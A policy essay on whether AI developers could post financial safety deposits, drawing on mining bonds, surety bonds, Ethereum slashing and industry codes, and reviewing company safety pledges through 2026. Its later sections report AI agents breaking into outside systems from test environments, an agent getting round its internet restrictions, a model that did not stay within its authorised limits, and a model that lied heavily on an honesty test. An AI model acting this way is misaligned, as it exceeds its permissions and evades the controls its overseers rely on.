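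Polluted water is a common reason that mine bonds fall short. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the original bond never includes the cost of treating it. By the time the pollution appears, the mine may be near the end of its life and the company unable to pay more. An AI developer's deposit could also be too small if the people approving the project assumed that some dangers would not arise and left them out of the calculation.

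According to GAO, coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of reclaiming the land in about 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent. In the other 26 percent, the authorities did not yet know whether it would be enough.

It is harder to say how many companies restored their land because of the bond. Mines abandoned before the 1977 law still needed at least $10.2 billion of work forty years later, which suggests that companies often didn't clean up when nothing forced them to. But the same law also introduced permits and regular inspections, so any improvement can't be attributed to the bonds alone. Boyd, who reviewed American bonding rules across several industries, concluded that they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery.

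Davis and Yang (2021) show in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs* that a government trying to maximise its revenue may reasonably demand a bond smaller than the full cost of reclamation. A government that expected large tax receipts from its leading AI company might likewise prefer a modest deposit.

### When a company's own finances stood in for a bond

Coal companies can meet the requirement by paying a surety company to guarantee the work or by handing over collateral such as cash, securities or a mortgage on land. Some states also accept a "self-bond", the company's own promise to pay, backed by its general finances. In 2017, regulators held $7.8 billion in surety bonds, $1.2 billion in collateral and $1.2 billion in self-bonds. Collateral is the closest of the three to a safety deposit, and about 80 percent of it was in Texas. Elsewhere, companies seem to have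 avoided tying up their own assets when they had an alternative.

Federal officials approved the rules for self-bonding in 1983. They thought some coal companies were so sound that bankruptcy was unlikely, and they wanted rules that regulators could apply without hiring financial experts. A company can qualify with a credit rating of A or better. Without that rating, it needs either a tangible net worth of at least $10 million or fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million. Its liabilities must also be no more than 2.5 times its net worth, and its short-term assets at least 1.2 times its short-term debts. A company's self-bonds may not exceed 25 percent of its tangible net worth in the United States.

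Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy. Estimates of their self-bonds vary. The federal mining office counted about $2 billion, while *Now is the time to end self-bonding*, from WORC, which campaigns against the practice, gives $2.3 billion. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* attributes $2.4 billion of a national total of $3.86 billion to companies then in bankruptcy. The highest estimate, about $3.6 billion, comes from securities filings cited by Insurance Journal (2016).

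The tests had failed partly because they relied on the previous year's accounts. A healthy subsidiary could also qualify even if its parent was in trouble, and state regulators had difficulty finding out what a company had pledged elsewhere. A company worth $1 billion could properly pledge up to $250 million, but if five states each accepted $100 million without knowing about the others, its pledges would total $500 million, twice the limit.

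In 2015 Wyoming decided that one mining company no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond with stronger security. Under the rules, a company that can't do this within 90 days must stop mining and start reclamation. The company went bankrupt without replacing the bond, but Wyoming let it carry on mining because a working mine could earn money for the clean-up. In return the state got a priority claim to $61 million, about 15 percent of the self-bond, if the company went into liquidation. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order.

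Wyoming may well have made the right choice for its land, but every company could see that the state did not enforce the 90-day limit when doing so would have hurt. The case is a clear example of the holder's temptation to forgive.

Taxpayers largely escaped the loss that critics feared from these three bankruptcies. By October 2017 the companies had completed their reorganisation plans, and had replaced all their self-bonds or were expected to do so. That outcome depended on the companies surviving. In a separate program, the government let coal companies insure themselves against claims from miners with black lung disease. GAO found that three companies that went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016 had posted collateral of $27.4 million, about 3 percent of the estimated $865 million in responsibility they passed to a federal trust fund.

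The federal mining office advised states in August 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, but withdrew the advice the following year. GAO then recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding, as the Bureau of Land Management had done for metal mines in 2001. The rules in force in July 2026 still allow self-bonds, though states can refuse them, and Virginia no longer accepts them. North Dakota, which held $211 million in self-bonds in 2017, changed another part of the system in March 2026 by adding conditions for land pledged as collateral, according to the Federal Register (2026).

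An AI developer that promised to pay a penalty out of its general funds would be offering a self-bond. Such a company's results on the coal tests would also be unstable. Anthropic's liabilities were about 19 times its net worth, according to its filing before its stock-market debut, and the limit is 2.5. Adding the $107.3 billion it then raised lowers the ratio to about 1.3. Even then, the 25 percent cap would limit its self-bonds to about $29 billion, less than a third of the illustrative $100 billion deposit calculated earlier.

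### Bonds against damage that nobody can predict

Reclamation is a familiar job whose cost engineers can estimate, but Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), proposed bonds for activities whose harm is uncertain. In the scheme described by Costanza and Cornwell in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (1992), a company would pay at once for any damage it was known to cause and post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it might cause in future. The bond would earn interest in escrow, and the company would get part of it back whenever it could show that the worst case was less serious than estimated. If damage occurred, the bond would pay for repairs and perhaps for compensation.

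This bond would also be compulsory, but its main attraction is that it might encourage companies to research the damage they could cause. Suppose the worst case for a new chemical is $1 billion of damage, and its maker must post a bond for that amount, which costs 5 percent a year to finance. If research showed that the damage could not exceed $200 million, the company would recover $800 million and save $40 million a year. It would therefore have a reason to study the risk or switch to a safer process, whereas at present it may prefer not to know. Because it would also have a reason to commission research biased in its favor, Costanza and Cornwell want a quasi-judicial body to decide on refunds using independent evidence, with the burden of proof on the company.

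They expect such a bond to cost very little on average, because the company would lose only the difference between the interest on the bond and what it could have earned by investing the money. For an AI developer that needs the money for computing power, that difference could be very large. They also accept that some small firms couldn't afford a bond, and consider this desirable because a firm that can't cover the damage it might do shouldn't leave the public to pay for it.

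If the worst case for advanced AI is a catastrophe that would cost more than any company owns, no developer could post a bond large enough to cover it, and requiring one would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but it is a different policy from a deposit that developers might choose to post. A safety deposit can be much smaller because it only has to exceed the gain from breaking a specific promise, though it could not pay for the catastrophe.

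In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) objected to the proposal for reasons labor economists had already explored. Some employers might like workers to post a bond and lose it if they shirk, but such bonds face three obstacles. The first is moral hazard, the temptation to behave badly when others can't easily check. An employer who keeps the bond of every worker he dismisses has a reason to invent misconduct. The second is that workers may lack the cash, and the third is that the law may restrict what an employer can take from them. A safety deposit faces all three obstacles, with billions of dollars at stake instead of a few months' wages.

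The same research offers substitutes that need less cash at the start, such as wages that rise over time. Suppose a worker produces $50,000 a year but earns $40,000 in his early years and $60,000 later. In each early year he in effect posts a $10,000 bond without needing savings, and he loses the accumulated amount if he is fired for shirking before the higher pay begins. A government that bought AI services could do something similar by holding back part of each payment until an outside evaluator had signed its report. This would build up a deposit from the developer's revenue. However, the deposit would start small, and the developer might be most tempted to cheat before it had grown.

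### Guarantors that choose whom to guarantee

Most coal companies use surety bonds, in which a surety company promises the regulator that it will pay, or do the work itself, if the mining company fails. Costanza and Cornwell put the fee at 1 to 5 percent of the bond. Before it signs, the surety decides whether the mining company is a good risk by examining its accounts, its record and its ability to do the job. A surety aims to have no claims, unlike an insurer, which expects some. If it has to pay, it tries to recover the money from the mining company.

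Companies are therefore sorted twice, first when they decide whether to apply and again when the surety decides whether to accept them. Suppose Alder and a more reckless developer each ask a surety to guarantee $25 million for a fee of 2 percent, or $500,000. The surety thinks Alder has a 1 percent chance of forfeiting the bond and the reckless developer has a 50 percent chance. If it could recover nothing from the developers after a forfeiture, it would expect to pay out $250,000 for Alder and $12.5 million for the other. It would accept Alder and refuse the reckless developer, even if that developer was eager to sign.

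But sureties expect to recover money from the companies they back, which affects whom they accept. If the reckless developer were rich enough for the surety to recover 98 percent of any payment, the surety's expected loss would fall to $250,000 and backing the developer would be profitable. A surety's approval may then show that a company can pay for its violations rather than that it will avoid them. Forbidding the surety to recover more than half of what it paid would give it a stronger reason to look for recklessness, but would also raise fees and weaken the penalty for the developer.

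Sureties can judge builders partly because many builders have finished or abandoned similar jobs before. They would have no such record for frontier AI developers. Even in mining, some sureties have stopped offering reclamation bonds, where a claim may arrive decades after the surety signs and water treatment can continue indefinitely. A surety can also fail, and GAO reports that regulators have sometimes struggled to judge whether a surety was financially sound.

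Construction also suggests how a customer can make bonds normal without imposing them on a whole industry. The Miller Act of 1935 requires builders to post performance bonds when they work for the US government, but leaves them free to work for other customers without one. A government could likewise require deposits from AI developers that want its contracts, and the value of those contracts would help to pay for a deposit that rivals had not matched.

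### Stakes that software can take

Ethereum, a public blockchain, uses something closer to a voluntary deposit. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. The operators who propose and approve new entries run "validators", and each validator must have at least 32 ether, the network's currency, at stake. Running a validator is optional, and operators earn an income from the network and can withdraw their stake when they leave.

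A validator commits a serious offence if it signs two different versions of the same block of transactions, or casts votes that contradict each other. Either could help an attacker rewrite the record. Every block and vote carries the validator's digital signature, so two conflicting signatures prove the offence. Anyone who finds them can submit them to the network, whose software then removes part of the stake and expels the validator, a penalty known as slashing. The loss is small if one validator offends alone, but it grows with the amount of stake slashed at around the same time, because an attack needs many validators acting together. If about a third of the network is involved, each offender can lose its entire stake.

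In Ethereum's first five years of staking, roughly 500 validators out of more than a million suffered this penalty. Many of the known cases were accidents, often caused by an operator running the same validator on two machines at once. The software penalizes honest mistakes as well as attacks, and operators accept that risk in return for the income. The low number may mean that stakes deter attacks, but it would also be low if hardly anyone had wanted to attack.

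Slashing avoids several of the problems that arise when a person holds the deposit. The software can't be lenient with a large validator, as Wyoming was with its coal company, and nobody has to sue. This works because the offence consists entirely of signed messages that the network can read. Ethereum has no comparable way to prove that a validator took a bribe in private.

Software could perhaps hold Alder's deposit and compare the date the evaluator signed its report with the date Alder signed the public release. Secret sales and shallow testing would still need a human judge.

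### A chemical industry code without sanctions

Responsible Care, a voluntary code without a deposit, shows what companies do when they give up little by joining and lose even less by breaking the rules. The American chemical industry's trade association started it in 1989, when the public had a low opinion of the industry after the deadly 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow codes of good environmental and safety practice. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, because acting as a regulator risks driving members away.

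In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the program's members with other American chemical companies, using the toxic pollution figures that factories report to the government. Companies that polluted more than was usual for their line of business were more likely to take part. Members then reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and apparently more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

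The comparison with non-members matters because pollution was falling throughout the industry, and someone who looked only at members might have credited the code for their lower pollution. Lenox attributed the industry-wide decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Dirtier companies had good reason to join. Suppose a reputation for responsibility is worth 5 to a clean company and 10 to a dirty one, because the dirty one has a worse record to make up for. Following the code costs the clean company 2 and the dirty one 12. If nobody checks, the dirty company joins, ignores the code and gains 10, while the clean company could gain only 5 by doing the same. If the association always catches and expels cheats before they benefit, the dirty company gains nothing by cheating and loses 2 by complying,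 so it stays out. The clean company still gains 3 by complying. Sanctions can therefore change who joins as well as how members behave.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses this problem of adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want. It draws partly on a comparison of four trade-association programs that Lenox and Nash published in 2003. A credible threat to expel members who broke the rules helped a program attract cleaner companies, while programs without such a threat tended to attract dirtier ones. Four programs are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from other differences between the industries, but the pattern matches the calculation above.

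Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the association had replaced its original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program that outsiders verified. King reports in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that the changes seem to have helped, since participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. He also cites evidence that the program raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. If an industry gets that benefit whether or not its members behave well, share prices are a poor measure of safety.

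Expulsion is a weak threat when a company can do nearly as well outside the association. Nash notes that chemical firms can enjoy many benefits of their association's work, such as its lobbying, without belonging to it. The association also loses fees each time it expels a member, and its largest members are the hardest to lose. A deposit would add a penalty that didn't depend on the value of membership, so an association could punish a large company without expelling it. But the dirty company in the example would then have less reason to join, and a code meant to clean up the whole industry would need another way to cover that company.

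## What AI developers' own commitments have been worth so far

AI developers have made many public safety promises, staking their reputations much as a depositor stakes cash. The record since 2023 gives some evidence of how much a company loses by breaking such a promise, and of whether the companies that refused to promise behaved worse than those that signed.

### The White House promises of 2023

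In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the US government in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They agreed to test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts. They also promised to protect their model weights, share information about dangers and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies made similar promises in September (White House, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. Fortune (2023) noted that the July 2023 text didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

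*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 83 percent, Anthropic 80 percent and Apple 13 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The average for that promise is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.

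A low score may only mean that a company did not disclose what it had done. Apart from one promise about public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish any evidence, and some security measures work better if they stay secret. A high score can also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but some got them because they made no models that generate either.

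The commitments seem to have picked out companies that already behaved as promised more than they changed how companies behaved. The first seven companies to sign scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did in its ordinary business. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise their products.

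Breaking these promises carried no penalty, and the government set up no way to find out who broke them. It is also hard to tell which companies refused to sign. xAI, Elon Musk's company, never signed, but it was just starting up in 2023 and the government may not have asked it to.

### Seoul and the companies' own policies

The next round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them, and four more companies joined later. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, which Gallagher cites in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. At least eight of the 20 signatories therefore neither published nor updated a policy that year.

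Gallagher uses findings from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to describe what happened to some of the policies. xAI met its February 2025 deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late. That version barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

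In February 2026, OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its policy seemed to require safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI said the policy was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release.

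Google promised in its policy to run a new evaluation whenever an update made a model materially better. The same month, it released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for the model it was supposedly based on. Google at first relied on its evaluation of the earlier model. A spokesperson later said that additional tests had confirmed the new version was safe.

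The Midas Project campaigns against weak policies, and the companies dispute some of its interpretations of their commitments. But a deposit contract would face the same disagreements about which models a rule covers, and a company with a billion dollars at stake would argue harder.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators and the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades.

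### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge was the best known of these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

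On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a third version without that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

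Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. A finding that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, so the policy put enormous pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Karnofsky also points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. One reader commented on the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had given him that impression by telling him, on more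 than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training wouldn't tolerate a promise that reduced their returns.

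Both sides have a point, because the text allowed revision but people relied on a stronger promise than it contained. A deposit contract that specified who could amend the promise would have shown from the start the difference between what the text said and what people believed.

Anthropic lost some trust by dropping the pledge, but apparently little else. It still led the safety index in July, and investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November. The valuation might have been higher had the company kept the pledge, but investors may equally have been glad that it didn't. Whatever loss the company expected did not deter it from dropping the pledge.

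A deposit might not have held Anthropic to the pledge either, since few companies would unilaterally post one large enough to bind them in a race. Karnofsky's account also suggests that a deposit could do harm if the developer still tested its own models. With billions of dollars depending on the result, the developer would be under even more pressure to find a model harmless.

### Restraint that companies had not promised

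Later that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

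Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and the company has reported four such cases, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

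OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

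These steps may have been expensive. By Gan's formula, a two-week lead is worth about 0.8 percent of the prize, or $10 billion if the prize equals OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion. The August pause probably cost much less than that, because it covered only part of the company's training. Still, OpenAI had never promised to pause, and doing so may have cost it more than any developer has paid for breaking a promise.

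But a rival couldn't have relied on these pauses in advance. Most were reactions to incidents, and each company decided for itself when to start again. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers also has reasons to stop other than caution about the race, including lawsuits and government investigations.

OpenAI came closer to keeping an earlier promise with its Astra model. Its policy requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger. In August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stronger controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

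Some of the year's other restraint came from the government. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, an American advocacy group.

The clearest new promise came on September 12, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The evaluators would know at once if a company later shut them out. One developer promised first and a rival followed, though the promise slows neither of them much.

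Neither company has been the first to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading developers' statements supporting a pause were all conditional on several companies in several countries stopping at once, on terms that others could verify. The proposals also left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

### Who signed the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a rough test of sorting, because some large developers refused to sign it. The AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet those duties and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

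Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while other companies have to find another way to show that they comply. The next table compares these choices with the grades the Future of Life Institute published a year later.

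| Company | Signed the code? | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | C+ (2.66) | B− |
| OpenAI | All | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | All | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | None | D+ (1.32) | C− |
| xAI | Safety and security only | F (0.65) | D |
| Mistral | All | F (0.33) | F |

Three of the four companies that signed the whole code took the top three places in the index, but the fourth, Mistral, came last of nine. Meta signed none of it, yet it ranked above Mistral and xAI and had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition. xAI signed the safety chapter and, in the same summer, released the coding model that exceeded xAI's own limit on lying. Signing the code is also one of the index's 37 indicators, so it slightly affects the grades.

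Six companies are too few to prove much, but there was little reason to expect signing to separate careful companies cleanly from careless ones. The Act binds everyone, so signing adds only a modest burden, and careless signatories get the same legal benefits as careful ones. Mistral is French and does much of its business in Europe, so it had a commercial reason to sign whatever its attitude to safety. Meta's refusal may reflect its lawyers' advice more than a wish to race.

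The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue, or about $1 billion for OpenAI on its 2026 forecast. But the Commission's power to impose them was due to begin only in August 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence. The grades therefore don't measure how companies behave once a violation could cost them that much.

### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

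Some American states have attached smaller financial penalties to developers' promises. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. As with a deposit, a company that breaks its own policy loses money.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. At its October revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in less than seven minutes. The maximum penalty is also a twentieth of what Alder would gain by skipping its test.

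A company that must follow its published policy also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic supported SB 53 but did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Instead, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate document, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards. A few weeks later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The pledge was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it probably carried no legal risk.

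Higher fines alone wouldn't solve this problem, because a company that has promised almost nothing has little to violate. ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the dangers involved.

Gallagher would prefer something like financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a government agency oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends laws like SB 53, arguing that AI is changing too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. A deposit agreement could avoid that objection by having rival developers write the promise together, since each would want the others' obligations to be strict. But each would also want its own obligations to be light, so they might all agree to a common promise that is easy to keep.

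### Pledging the winnings

Under the Windfall Clause, developers would promise to donate much of any extreme profits from AI. This weakens the reason to rush by making winning less valuable, and it requires neither a deposit nor a finding that anyone was unsafe. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack modelled how such a promise would affect a race between developers.

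In their model, each firm chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. "Enmity", e, measures how bad losing the race is for a firm, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A firm with a small lead and high enmity will therefore take large risks.

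Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, on a scale where complete safety would set it back by 1, and enmity, e, is 0.8. Its chance of avoiding disaster is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent. Bova and colleagues show that if both firms pledge a share t of the prize to charity, and regard a donation as d times as bad as a disaster, they behave as if enmity had fallen to e(1 − t)/(1 − td). If t is 0.5 and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.44 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45 percent.

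| Average payoff, where winning the whole prize safely is worth 1 | No clause | Half the prize pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.25 | 0.405 |
| Loser | 0.05 | 0.225 |

Both firms gain, even though the winner gives away half its profits. A pledge of about 79 percent would make the winner completely safe in this example. Bova and colleagues find that firms join more often when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

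Like a reciprocal deposit, the clause in this model takes effect only if every competitor signs. It costs nothing until somebody wins, avoiding the financing cost that makes a large deposit unattractive. But like any claim on future profits, it depends on a court that can make the winner pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

The result also depends on how much firms value the donations. If they regarded a donation as being as bad as losing to their rival, so that d were also 0.8, pledging half the prize would raise the chance of avoiding disaster only from 25 to 30 percent. The winner's average payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.18, so it would not want to sign. The pledged money would therefore have to go to causes the companies value, whereas a forfeited deposit should go to a recipient the depositor doesn't care about.

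### The accord of September 2026

Mascellino reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries no penalties, though President Trump called it morally binding. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside audit, and an independent board committee that oversees the work. Microsoft and Amazon both made the 2023 promises but are not among the accord's six signatories, though it is unclear whether they declined.

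The accord was partly a response to the year's incidents. It calls for companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents.

At a meeting with officials on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will only "aim to" meet by the January date.

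These promises have dates, which makes them much easier to check than those of 2023. Hiring an auditor by December 31 would be a good condition to attach to a deposit, although a company could choose a lenient auditor. Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. A rival may therefore learn that an audit took place but not what it found, and an unfavourable report may not even damage the company's reputation.

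### Who might post money first

No developer seems to have offered a financial bond by December 2026, and the best-known proposals of that autumn used other tools. Anthropic's draft bill would let the US government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The bill would also require testing and regular reviews by independent evaluators.

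The closest thing to a call for bonds was an October opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. It urged Congress to require liability and "financial backstops" before AI developers could sell shares to the public. These measures would be compulsory, and the article expresses doubt that any payment afterwards could make up for an existential catastrophe.

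The article also reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. The company must therefore pay roughly $41 billion a year even if it slows down and earns less. These contracts give it a financial reason not to slow down, and they are far larger than any safety deposit it is likely to post.

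A deposit backing a unilateral pause would therefore be a bad bargain for any of the leading companies. One backing a narrower promise, such as keeping evaluators inside the company, could be worthwhile if customers or governments rewarded it. After its incidents in 2026, OpenAI may most need the trust a deposit could bring, but financing one would be expensive. xAI and Meta have worse safety grades to make up for, so they might prefer a promise nobody enforces to one backed by money, much as dirtier chemical companies were drawn to Responsible Care.

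Anthropic probably has the most to gain by going first. It has the best safety grades and plenty of cash from its share sale, but it has also shown that it will rewrite a promise that becomes too expensive. If it deposited $1 billion against its promise to admit evaluators, financing the deposit at 10 percent would cost $100 million a year, about 0.1 percent of its revenue at the October rate. The deposit would make the promise more believable in ordinary times, but it would be too small when the temptation to break the promise was greatest. A one-week lead is worth about $6 billion on Gan's figures, so Anthropic could still profit by shutting out evaluators who were about to delay a major release.
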